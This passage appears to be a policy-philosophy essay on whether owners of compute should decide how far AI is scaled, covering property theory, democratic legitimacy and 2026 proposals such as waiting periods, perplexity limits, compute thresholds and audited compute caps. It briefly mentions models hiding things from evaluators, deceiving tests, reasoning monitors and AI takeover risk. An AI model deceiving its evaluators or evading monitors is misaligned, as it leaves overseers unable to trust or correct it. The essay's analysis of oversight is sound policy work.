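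*Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, a later reply to Cohen, agrees that property is power over people but adds that much depends on which people. People who favor strong property rights want the state's help in dealing with strangers, buyers and sellers, but would rather it stayed out of their relations with neighbors and those who share the property. A data center owner, for example, wants the police to stop thieves and the courts to make customers pay, but is less willing to accept rules that neighbors ask for. Those at risk from a powerful model resemble neighbors, though there are far more of them. So an owner can accept Cohen's whole description of property and still resist the regulator.

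Neither Cohen nor Hale thought he had refuted private property. Cohen conceded that civilized life may require economic compulsion, and warned that continual changes in property law would discourage enterprise. *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026), a libertarian newsletter post, complains that progressive legal scholars and some conservatives now quote Hale as if he had condemned capitalism. Hale's own text supports the complaint. He wrote that moving control of a factory from its owner to public officials "would neither add to nor subtract from the constraint" on everybody else.

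Cohen and Hale do show that when the state leaves a decision to owners, the owners govern. After the US Supreme Court struck down a minimum wage law, Cohen described the result as a transfer of sovereignty from the state to employers. By the same reasoning, a legislature that lets the owners of compute decide how far to scale AI has given them a power, and it needs a reason for giving it to them rather than to someone else.

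### Companies as governments

Two political theorists have gone further and treated companies as governments. Furendal cites Robert Dahl, who argued in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985) that whatever justifies democracy in a state also justifies it in a business. Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Private Government* (2017) that an employer who can give orders and punish disobedience is governing, and that most employees have little say in how they are governed. She answered the objection that employees can quit by pointing out that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate.

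Both were mainly concerned with a company's employees. Dahl wanted employees to govern their firms with one vote each. Applied to OpenAI, his proposal would give the decision about scaling to a few thousand employees, most of whom would gain a lot if the company grew. It would give no say to people outside the company, such as the Chilean fisherman.

The political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) offers a better parallel for outsiders in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. She compares AI companies to the East India Company, a private firm that collected taxes, raised armies and ran courts for millions of people in the eighteenth century. Those people weren't its shareholders, and most weren't its employees. The comparison exaggerates what AI companies do now, since OpenAI has no army and can't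 tax anyone. But the East India Company shows that a company can come to govern people who never agreed to deal with it.

### Authority, or only freedom to act?

Starting a training run, unlike banning smoking in restaurants, does not tell the public what to do, and this is a serious difficulty for the argument. The developer may only be doing something the law permits, like a driver who slightly increases the danger to everyone on the road, and nobody expects drivers to have special authority to make a trip.

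Suppose the developer claims only that the law currently lets him decide. Then he has no complaint if the law changes. The right to decide how far to scale AI belongs to whoever makes the law, and the critics are right that ownership does not confer it. If he instead objects that a legislature ought to leave his training runs alone because the machines are his, he is asking others to accept his decision as settled, which is a claim to authority that he has to justify.

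An owner could take a position between these by claiming a right over his machines that even legislatures ought to respect, without claiming authority over anyone. A writer does the same when she denies that the legislature may censor her book. But such rights have limits. A right to publish doesn't include a right to shout through a stranger's window all night, and few defenders of property think that it includes a right to expose strangers to grave danger. So this defense helps the owner only if he can first show that scaling AI doesn't pose such a danger, which is a dispute about AI rather than property.

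If the owner does claim authority, one influential account of what could justify it is the service conception, which the legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended in *The Problem of Authority*. Roughly, one person has legitimate authority over another if the second will act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following the first person's instructions than by relying on her own judgment. The matter must also be one where acting correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. A hiker who can't read the snow does well to obey a mountain guide about the route, but the guide has no authority over whom she marries.

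On Raz's test, an AI developer could have authority over some people on some questions. A hospital that wants to know which tasks a model can't be trusted with will probably do better to follow the developer's instructions than to guess. It is harder to believe that the public does better by accepting the developer's judgment of how much risk the public should bear, since the developer earns money by accepting more risk and fears losing to its rivals if it accepts less. Ownership makes no difference in either case, because the developer's authority would depend on the quality of its judgment, which owning the infrastructure does not improve.

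The political philosopher Robert Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, defends a different test, the principle of all affected interests, which says that everyone whose interests a decision will probably affect should have a part in making it. Someone with excellent judgment may fail this test, because people can have a claim to take part in a decision even if others would decide better. Owning the machines doesn't entitle someone to decide alone either. It gives the owner an interest in the outcome, so he should get a vote, along with everyone else affected.

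### What sets scaling apart

Most uses of property affect other people. A new bakery may put the one across the street out of business, and the inventors of the spreadsheet didn't ask bookkeepers for permission. If affecting third parties were enough to take a decision away from an owner, owners would decide almost nothing. The argument therefore needs a reason to treat scaling differently from other uses of property.

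Judged by expected harm, scaling AI is less special than critics sometimes suggest. As an invented example, suppose a training run has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills ten million people. The expected number of deaths is 100. Some coal power stations have caused more deaths than that through air pollution, and their owners were allowed to run them. But the owner of a power station needs a permit and has to obey emission limits, and hardly anyone considers this a serious violation of property rights. Public limits on scaling would therefore be less unusual than owners sometimes suggest.

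Irreversibility is a second candidate, though many harmless acts, such as tearing down your own garden shed, can't be undone either. Irreversibility matters mainly because we usually let people act first and deal with the damage later, when a court awards compensation, customers go elsewhere, or voters change the rules. The limits of liability in a catastrophe apply to the other remedies too. New rules can't recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded, and they can't help if nobody survives.

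Stanger puts most weight on the ability to leave an AI system. She argues that users have no say in the system's rules and can't take with them the months of conversation and correction that made it useful. In her view, being able to leave is what makes a person a citizen rather than a subject. She wants users to be able to move their history from one company to another, as they can already move a phone number.

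Kasy helps to explain why there are so few companies to move to. He cites a scaling law that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2022. If a language model has *N* weights and learns from *D* units of text, its average prediction error is about

*E* + *A*/*N*<sup>0.34</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>0.28</sup>

where *A* and *B* are constants and *E* is the error that no model can avoid, because language is partly unpredictable. Halving the second term, the error that comes from the limited size of the model, takes 2<sup>1/0.34</sup> times as many weights, or nearly eight times as many. Kasy concludes that clever design alone could not win the race to dominate the industry, and that the cost of scale made it impossible for noncommercial laboratories to compete.

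Portability would help Stanger's users, but it wouldn't do much for people outside the system. Someone who moves his chat history from OpenAI to Anthropic is just as exposed to OpenAI's next training run as he was before. Exit would protect people from scaling only if they could escape its consequences, and they can't do that even by moving to another country.

None of these features is enough alone, but together they undermine the usual case for letting an owner act first and answer for it later. The bakery owner can go ahead because the harm he might do is limited and the remedies for it are good. The argument about AI is therefore weakest when it rests on job losses, and much stronger when it rests on a risk of mass death. Ordinary job losses resemble the ruin of the old bakery, and governments can respond to them with taxes and benefits as they happen. Critics who want to take decisions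 about scaling away from owners because of job losses need to show that the losses would be too sudden or too large for this response.

### Training and release

A trained model that nobody runs is a long list of numbers on a disk. Defenders of owners' authority may therefore accept public limits on releasing a model but insist that training one is a private matter, like writing a book and never publishing it.

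The comparison is weak because a model can cause harm without being released. A thief can copy the weights, after which the developer's decision not to release them offers no protection. Developers also let models use computers and write software during training and testing, so a model can do damage then too. OpenAI paused training and testing in September, which it would have had little reason to do if harm could come only from release.

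Internal deployment raises a further problem if developers use a model to help build its successor. The effects on the public may then come mostly from later models, and by the time one of them is ready for release, developers will have made the important choices several generations earlier. A public that decides only about release would decide too late to affect those choices.

So the argument applies to training, though hardly to a student who trains a small model to recognize birdsong. It gets stronger as a training run becomes more likely to produce a model that could escape, attack other computers or speed up the development of its successors. Publishing the weights of such a model is the clearest case, because the developer can't take them back.

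Stanger applies the argument to a decision not to release. In April 2026, Anthropic kept its most capable model from the public and offered it to about 50 vetted partners. She accepts that this may have been responsible, but objects that a private firm decided it alone, without public deliberation or accountability. Her objection is weaker here than it would be against a release, because holding a model back exposes nobody to a new danger, and owning something normally includes the right not to share it. The choice of partners is more troubling. If the model could find weaknesses in other people's software, Anthropic was deciding who could fix their software first, which is the power over people in need that Cohen described.

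### Who should decide instead

The case against letting the owners of compute decide how far AI is scaled doesn't show that anyone else, such as a government, has the right to decide. When the British Crown took over the government of India from the East India Company in 1858, Indians had no more choice about their new public ruler than they'd had about the private one. The case against the Company was good, but it didn't show that the Crown had a right to rule.

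Furendal, Kasy and Stanger give different reasons for denying that owners should decide how far AI is scaled. Furendal objects that the general electorate never authorized the people who run AI companies, even if they happen to want what the public wants. He believes the public should decide the pace of progress democratically, and it might well choose to go fast. Yet he doesn't conclude that the public must own the companies. Some of his reasons support only compensation. He suggests, for example, that AI companies have enclosed a "digital commons" of human writing and art and should share the proceeds, but a tax could achieve that while leaving the companies in control of scaling. He finds collective ownership most compelling if private companies become powerful enough to undermine the democratic institutions that are supposed to regulate them, though this leaves open whether public ownership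 would give the public control.

Kasy cares less about who owns the shares than about who chooses what AI systems aim for. He wants the people a system affects to have a say over its objective, so gig workers, for example, would help govern a gig-work platform. It is harder to picture how this would work for scaling, which affects all groups at once.

Stanger distrusts the state nearly as much as the companies. She criticizes a June 2026 US framework that gives the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models, because the tests that determine which models are covered are classified. She wants civil society, starting with public libraries, to build and govern a federated alternative. That might give people AI they can trust, but it would not stop a company outside the federation from training any model it likes.

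These proposals rest on several possible sources of authority. Consent is the most attractive, because nobody can complain about a risk they freely accepted. But it is useless for a decision that affects eight billion people, since any one of them could block it or demand a fortune for agreeing. Consent through terms of service is easier to get but carries much less authority. Furendal describes how Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers had answered each other's questions since 2008, sold AI developers access to the answers. When contributors complained, the company pointed to its terms of service, which many of them had accepted before anyone thought of such a use.

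A democratic vote doesn't require everyone to agree, but it does require deciding who can vote. Goodin starts from the principle of all affected interests, which says that everyone a decision affects should have a vote on it. He argues that we can't identify those people before the vote, because whom the decision affects depends on its outcome. He therefore includes everyone who would probably be affected by any possible outcome of any possible agenda, which in practice means the whole world voting on everything. He argues that including people with no stake does no harm, because they will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. Future people also have a stake but can't vote, so someone would have to represent them, as a guardian represents a child.

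Goodin admits that a world democracy may be impossible to reach, and perhaps undesirable in the world as it is. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that his broad reading is the only coherent one, but that it can no longer be used to decide where one electorate should end and another begin, which was the principle's purpose. This is a serious defect for most decisions, because it would be absurd to ask the whole world about a bus route in Leeds, but it is much less absurd to ask everybody about a training run that might endanger them all.

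Existing electorates are national. In Open Forum's *Gods and demons*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argues that a democratic state has a legitimacy no company can match, because it exists to serve all its people and has to answer to them. He quotes Altman asking whether elected governments or "unelected private companies" should have more power over advanced AI. The elected government has the better claim of the two, but only over its own people. Americans make up about 4% of humanity, and the other 96% can't vote out either an American president or Altman.

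Voters also know little about training runs. Kasy suggests sortition, in which a random and representative group meets regularly, studies a question and then decides, much like a jury. He also suggests liquid democracy, in which each person may vote on an issue or hand the vote to someone she trusts, who may pass it on again. Stanger reports a test of something close to sortition. In 2024, Taiwan invited 447 citizens, recruited by a text-message lottery, to discuss online what platforms should do about deepfake investment scams. Many at first favored forcing platforms to reveal how their algorithms work, but support fell by 27.5 points after they considered the drawbacks. So ordinary people can change their minds about a technical subject when they have time to study it. But the participants did not have to estimate the chance that a model would escape its developer's control, which is much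 harder than deciding what to do about fraudulent advertisements.

Expertise looks better suited to that question, and Raz's test seems to favor experts whenever they judge better than voters do. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the test therefore fails to capture the conditions under which a democracy has legitimate authority. If a panel of scientists made slightly better decisions than an elected parliament, most of us would still hesitate to let the panel overrule the parliament, and that hesitation seems reasonable even if we trust the scientists. Besides, AI experts specialize in what a model might do, not in whether a cure for Alzheimer's disease is worth a 1% chance of disaster.

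If people should have a say because they are exposed to harm, it seems to follow that those with the most to lose should have the most say. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Torbjörn Tännsjö distinguishes giving everyone affected an equal chance to take part from giving each person influence in proportion to their stake. He thinks the proportional version fits better if the point of democracy is to add up people's interests. Suppose a new data center would cost each of 100 neighbors $50 a month and save each of 1,000 distant customers $2 a month. The customers would win an equal vote by 1,000 to 100, but the neighbors would win by 5,000 to 2,000 if votes were weighted by stake. Blocking the data center would also leave people better off in total.

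Weighting votes by stake works for a noisy data center because we can more or less measure the noise. With scaling, people disagree about what the stakes are. Someone who thinks the next model has a 10% chance of killing her has an enormous stake in stopping it, while her neighbor, who thinks the chance is zero and hopes the model will cure his cancer, has an enormous stake in going ahead. To weight their votes, somebody must first decide how dangerous the model is, which is the question they wanted to vote on. Exposure to harm is therefore a better reason for giving people a hearing, or a right to compensation, than for giving them a particular number of votes.

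It may be best for experts to estimate the danger and a representative body to decide how much of it to accept, since each would be doing the part it is better at. But this leaves open whom the body should represent. People in Indonesia would have had no more say in choosing a panel of Americans drawn by lot than they have in choosing OpenAI's board.

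## Private ownership with legal limits on scaling

A government could let AI companies keep their chips, models and profits and take away only their final say on how far to scale. It would then regulate OpenAI roughly as a building inspector regulates a restaurant. Several American proposals from the autumn of 2026 take this form. They differ in what would lead the government to refuse further scaling and in whether anyone could enforce the refusal.

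### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has made the most detailed proposal, which would bind his own company. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he asked in June for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the same summer, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello.

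In November, Amodei outlined a federal law that would apply only to frontier companies and be built on five principles. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes what each principle would require.

One legal limit would be a required risk assessment, in which a company would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it started training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to report serious incidents. Writing on thezvi, Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone can specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to satisfy SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, in addition to its existing scaling policy.

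Companies would lose the final say through testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and national security risks. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.

A regulator deciding whether to stop a training run before it begins can't test the finished model, so it would have to judge from other evidence, such as how the previous model behaved, how much compute the company planned to use, and how well the company protected its weights. The regulator could also test the model partway through training and stop the run then. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argue in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that neither scientists nor regulators can yet reliably tell how dangerous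 a model might become. If they are right, case-by-case approval could leave companies doing the same dangerous things with a regulator's permission.

That objection is serious, but it supports refusing permission when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, not leaving the decision to the company, which can't tell either. Much therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. When nobody knows, the training run goes ahead if the regulator must show that the model is dangerous, but not if the company must show that it is safe. The "unacceptable risk" standard could put the burden on either.

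Embedded evaluators would help the regulator learn what happens inside AI companies. Amodei wants every frontier company to give outsiders the kind of access an employee has, an idea he takes from banking, where supervisors work next to the bank's own staff. Even without a veto, these evaluators would be useful because they would see the failed experiments and internal arguments that a company might leave out of its report. This partly answers Hayek's point that such knowledge stays with the people on the spot.

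The remaining two principles concern speed. One is a waiting period for models that help to build their successors. The other is what Amodei calls pacing the frontier, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes two forms it could take. The law could limit how much compute companies use to make models more capable, or it could block the training and deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers capability thresholds but proposes no numbers himself. He would leave those to a qualified agency such as CAISSI, which already works with Anthropic on testing.

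He wants all this in law because a single company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger everybody. The federal law would set a minimum and let states set stricter rules. A company that obeyed the law and had a regulator's approval would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

### The wait before a model helps build its successor

Amodei distinguishes using AI to help with development from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without people taking part. Michael Parekh (2026), in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, describes a stage between these two, in which AI does most of the experiment design and coding while people supervise. He thinks the industry has reached this stage.

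The waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days. If a developer finished training a significantly more capable model on March 1, a 90-day wait would mean its researchers could not use the model to write code, design experiments or produce data for the next frontier model until May 30. They could keep using the older model, and narrow exceptions would let them use the new one for safety work. The agency could extend the wait considerably, for example if evaluators found that the model was hiding something.

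A required wait before building each new model is a mild restriction while a new generation takes six months anyway, because researchers can still get a lot done with the older model. It becomes much stricter as AI gets faster at building AI. If each model could design and train its successor in a week, an unrestricted company might go through fifty generations in a year. If it had to wait 90 days before each week of building, it would get through about four, and with a 60-day wait about five. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, which would allow about 17. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow over time.

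If the wait applies only to a "significantly" more capable model, a company could avoid it by making a series of improvements, each too small to trigger it. To prevent this, the law would have to compare each new model with the last one that completed the full wait. It would also have to cover models still in training, since a half-trained model may already be better at research than its predecessor. And if the developer sold access during the wait, a rival could use the model to build its own successor, so the ban would have to apply to customers too.

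Routine development is hard to distinguish from self-improvement, so Jackson makes the distinction one of her main questions in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, considers the proposed waits too short and told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The arithmetic partly supports him, because the wait sets a firm limit of four generations a year but doesn't limit how large each step is. Only the capability thresholds would do that, and they don't have numbers yet.

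### OpenAI's limits and perplexity

OpenAI published a proposal a few hours after Amodei's. It wants to limit how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. OpenAI also wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

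This goes further than Amodei's plan in one way. Amodei would let companies pass a threshold once safety had caught up, while Altman and Brockman would keep some limit however far safety research had advanced, and raise it as humans became more capable. But they don't say what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

They would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability it gave to the token that actually came *i*th, then over *n* tokens

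loss = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>n</sub>)

and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Suppose a text has only two tokens, and the model gave the right answers probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

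OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed this measure eight days before the company's statement. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict, or equivalently to compress, an enormous body of data. A limit on perplexity would therefore apply to general ability, without anyone having to foresee which skills will appear. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers it to a limit on compute because developers keep getting more out of the same amount of compute.

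Pachocki published figures from OpenAI, which Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

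If legislators set a legal limit at 0.1 below the current best model, developers would have reached it in about four and a half years at the old rate, but would reach it in under eight months at the new one. Whoever set the limit would need the power to revise it quickly and access to the companies' unpublished figures.

Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki admits. Developers use different test texts, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach, and close to that value a small improvement may mean a big jump in intelligence. The most awkward weakness is that perplexity doesn't capture gains that come after pretraining, since letting a model reason step by step before it answers makes it far more capable but doesn't improve its perplexity.

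The same is true of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve as well. He calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks a complete system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks. For example, a company could stop pretraining just short of the limit and put all its remaining compute into reinforcement learning.

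Companies normally want their models to do well on tests, but under a perplexity limit a company could also cheat by making its model look worse than it is. A company that knew the test text came from a software codebase could leave similar code out of pretraining and add it later. To prevent this, an outside examiner would need secret test texts and access to the model at every stage. There is also no obvious perplexity score that corresponds to human-level ability, since language models became better than people at guessing the next token while they were still bad at most other things. So perplexity may help to compare one model with another, but it can't by itself measure how much smarter than people AI has become.

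The largest gap in OpenAI's proposal is who would judge whether a developer had met its requirements. Before a model passed the first threshold, its developer would have to show that people could monitor it. Pachocki suggests as one possible milestone a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he specifies neither how to measure success nor who would verify it. Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX would also all have to agree to the limits, and such an agreement among competitors might break competition law unless a legislature permitted it. The proposal would change how the companies decide whether to scale, but the final decision would remain theirs until someone outside them could refuse.

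### A voluntary accord and a ban

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei adds that it encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

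An auditor may still make a difference in a lawsuit, because directors who receive an unfavorable report in writing will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know. But a company breaks no law if it reads the report and trains the model anyway.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. In September they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which, according to Common Dreams, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation was in place. The companies could keep their data centers, but no agency could license them to build superintelligence there, however good their safeguards.

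A permanent ban defines forbidden models by their capabilities, which a developer may not know until after training. The temporary pause would avoid this problem by stopping companies well before they reached those capabilities. When Congress replaced the pause with regulation, it would need an earlier sign of danger, such as compute or performance on tests, so even under the bill, legislators would face the questions that Amodei's plan raises.

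On thezvi, Mowshowitz asks Amodei, who opposes a halt, whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If so, his disagreement with Sanders and Casar is mostly about what other countries would do. If not, he thinks the benefits of continuing justify the risk, a judgment critics say his industry shouldn't make for everyone.

### Compute thresholds

A regulator who wants to act before training begins can use one number that the developer knows in advance, which is the amount of compute the training run will take. For a typical language model it is roughly

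training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The 6 comes from counting operations. When the model reads a token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes two operations plus four. A model with 500 billion weights that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about

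6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and this exceeds that threshold. It is below the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold in California's SB 53, so the developer in this example would have extra duties in Europe but none under the Californian law. If the developer doubled both the weights and the tokens, it would need 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and exceed both thresholds. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, also exceeds both.

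A company that passes one of these thresholds must take steps such as assessing risks or reporting incidents, but may still train the model. A legislature could instead ban training above the same threshold, or require a license for it. Either would be a much greater restriction and would need a better argument for the particular number.

Compute is only a rough sign of danger. A very large model that forecasts the weather may be harmless, while a smaller one that specializes in designing viruses may be dangerous. The formula also covers only pretraining, so a law has to say separately whether reinforcement learning counts toward the total. California's law counts it. A fixed threshold also catches less over time as developers learn to do more with the same compute. Still, an engineer can do this calculation quickly by hand before the company has spent any money, whereas a test of whether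 the model will deceive its evaluators has to wait until the model is finished. It therefore makes sense for a regulator to use compute to decide which training runs to examine, and other evidence to decide which ones to stop.

### Whether limits protect the leading companies

Some opponents think established AI companies want regulation because it would keep out competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. In August 2026 he attacked the idea of an AI agency as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American motor vehicle offices known for their queues. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks it would hobble the US technology industry while models waited in line. The magazine replies that many industries do well despite safety regulation.

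Whether a compute threshold protects large companies depends on where it is set and how much compliance costs. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP then takes about seven million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, while one of 10<sup>26</sup> costs about $140 million. Suppose also that compliance costs each company above the threshold $5 million a year. If the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>, this adds more than a third to the cost of a startup's first run at that scale, but equals only 0.01% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026.

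So the charge is somewhat convincing against a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> with expensive duties, and much less so against one of 10<sup>26</sup>. Legislators can also exempt small companies directly. Lawfare discusses bills that apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, though startups dispute that this frees them from the burden. Amodei's law would also exempt smaller companies. But a newcomer would face all the rules just as it became a serious competitor, and it would have less experience of satisfying regulators than Anthropic has.

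Amodei's waiting period would instead help the leading company's rivals, so a company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for it. The leader couldn't use its best model for research for 90 days, which would give its rivals that long to catch up, and American developers are often only a few months apart.

The economist Alex Tabarrok offers a different reply to Sacks. According to UA.News, he argues that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public and many of them distrust the industry. This is a fair answer to the suggestion of a plot, but the rules could still harm competitors, because a rule can favor large companies even if nobody designed it to.

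Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence of self-interest. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, agrees with many of the proposals in Amodei's essay but says the company has backed only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic harm. After the draft leaked, one of Anthropic's senior lobbyists promised to revise it. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes to test whether Anthropic would support it.

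### Auditing compute and capping research

Amodei set aside a direct limit on the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, explains how such a limit might work. It proposes that companies disclose what they use their compute for, and then move much of it away from capabilities research.

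The disclosures depend on a log of every job run on the company's chips. For each job, the company would record who ran it, on what kind of chip, for how long, and with which model or data. It would convert usage of different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs into categories using both AI and human judgment. The "capabilities" category would include any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. This would cover training a larger model, experimenting on better algorithms, and running a model internally to help with either.

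In the website version of the plan, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing the results every two weeks, after an independent auditor has checked them. Each report would describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities. The company would pick them at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen, so readers could judge whether the classification was honest. Dean and Larsen would eventually put the figures in financial disclosures or another legal channel where false statements carry real liability.

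In one example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. Another 2% serves customers but also feeds back into training, so about 66% goes to capabilities. After a reallocation, capabilities would get 20% and customers 51%, and most of the rest would go to safety research and misuse monitoring.

A ban on training may leave expensive chips idle, but under this plan the company can keep earning money from them by selling more AI to more people. It would probably have to lower its prices to find that many customers, but its investors should still lose much less than they would on a data center that nobody may use.

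Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping the share of compute used for capabilities at 15% from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in capability as AI improves AI, by a year. They stress that they aren't very confident in any detail. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Going from 66% to 15% cuts the compute for capabilities by a factor of 4.4. If a company's total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has, its compute for capabilities returns to the old level in about 15 months. This assumes that the company keeps buying chips at the same rate, that only compute matters, and that nobody cheats. Researchers with less compute would probably choose their experiments more carefully, which would shorten the delay.

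Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too short to prevent a takeover by AI, and they would use it to prepare something more durable. The logs would be useful even without a cap. For example, an auditor could use them to check that a company was keeping to Amodei's waiting period, by seeing whether the new model had run any jobs that fed into its successor.

The obvious ways to cheat are to label capabilities research as safety work or to do it on chips the auditor doesn't know about. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to evade it. They believe additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which is two-fifths more than the law allowed.

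### How to share out a cap

A cap set at the same percentage for every company still lets the company with the most compute do the most research. The table applies such a cap to Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five developers were using in December 2025, and also shows the result of dividing the same total equally.

| Developer | 15% of its own compute (H100-equivalents) | Equal share of the same total | Equal share as a percentage of its own compute |
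| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 261,000 | 184,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 237,000 | 184,000 | 12% |
| Anthropic | 179,000 | 184,000 | 15% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 149,000 | 184,000 | 18% |
| SpaceXAI | 92,000 | 184,000 | 30% |

Under the percentage rule, OpenAI could do almost three times as much capabilities research as SpaceXAI. The rule would also reward companies for owning or renting more compute, since any company could raise its research allowance by acquiring more chips and renting most of them out.

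Basing allowances on legal title would produce an even stranger result. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware, so they would get almost nothing and would have to buy allowances from companies such as Google and Microsoft. Google owns about five million H100-equivalents, and 15% of that is 750,000, almost half of the total DeepMind was using. The rule would hardly constrain DeepMind, but it could leave two of its main rivals unable to compete. If a legislature took the final say from owners and then shared out the cap in proportion to ownership, it would return much of that power to them.

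Governments have often given existing companies most of the allowances under a new limit, because those companies then accept it more readily. When the United States capped sulfur dioxide from power stations in 1990, Congress gave most of the allowances free to existing plants, largely according to how much fuel they had burned in the mid-1980s. This did little harm to the law's purpose, because a ton of sulfur dioxide does similar damage whoever emits it. With AI, it matters who gets the allowances, because a careful developer and a reckless one can do very different things with the same compute.

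Equal shares would remove the advantage of size, but they would also narrow the gaps between developers, which might make each more afraid of being overtaken. The legislature would also have to decide who gets a share. If every developer counts, Google could set up three subsidiaries and claim three shares. If only the present five count, the law protects them from every future competitor, as Sacks would expect. A legislature could treat companies under common control as one and reserve part of the total for newcomers, though once that part was used up, each additional newcomer would reduce everyone else's share.

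In an auction, the government would sell permits for a fixed total, and universities and startups could bid too. The public would receive the money. Prices would show who expected to gain most from the research, the kind of information Hayek thought prices conveyed well, and the fixed total would address a danger that prices don't reflect. But Google can outbid a university for almost anything. The highest bid may also come from the developer least worried about what could go wrong, for the same reason that the most optimistic actor tends to decide in the unilateralist's curse. Limiting how many permits one company may hold would reduce the advantage of Google's wealth, but developers with misplaced optimism could still outbid more cautious ones.

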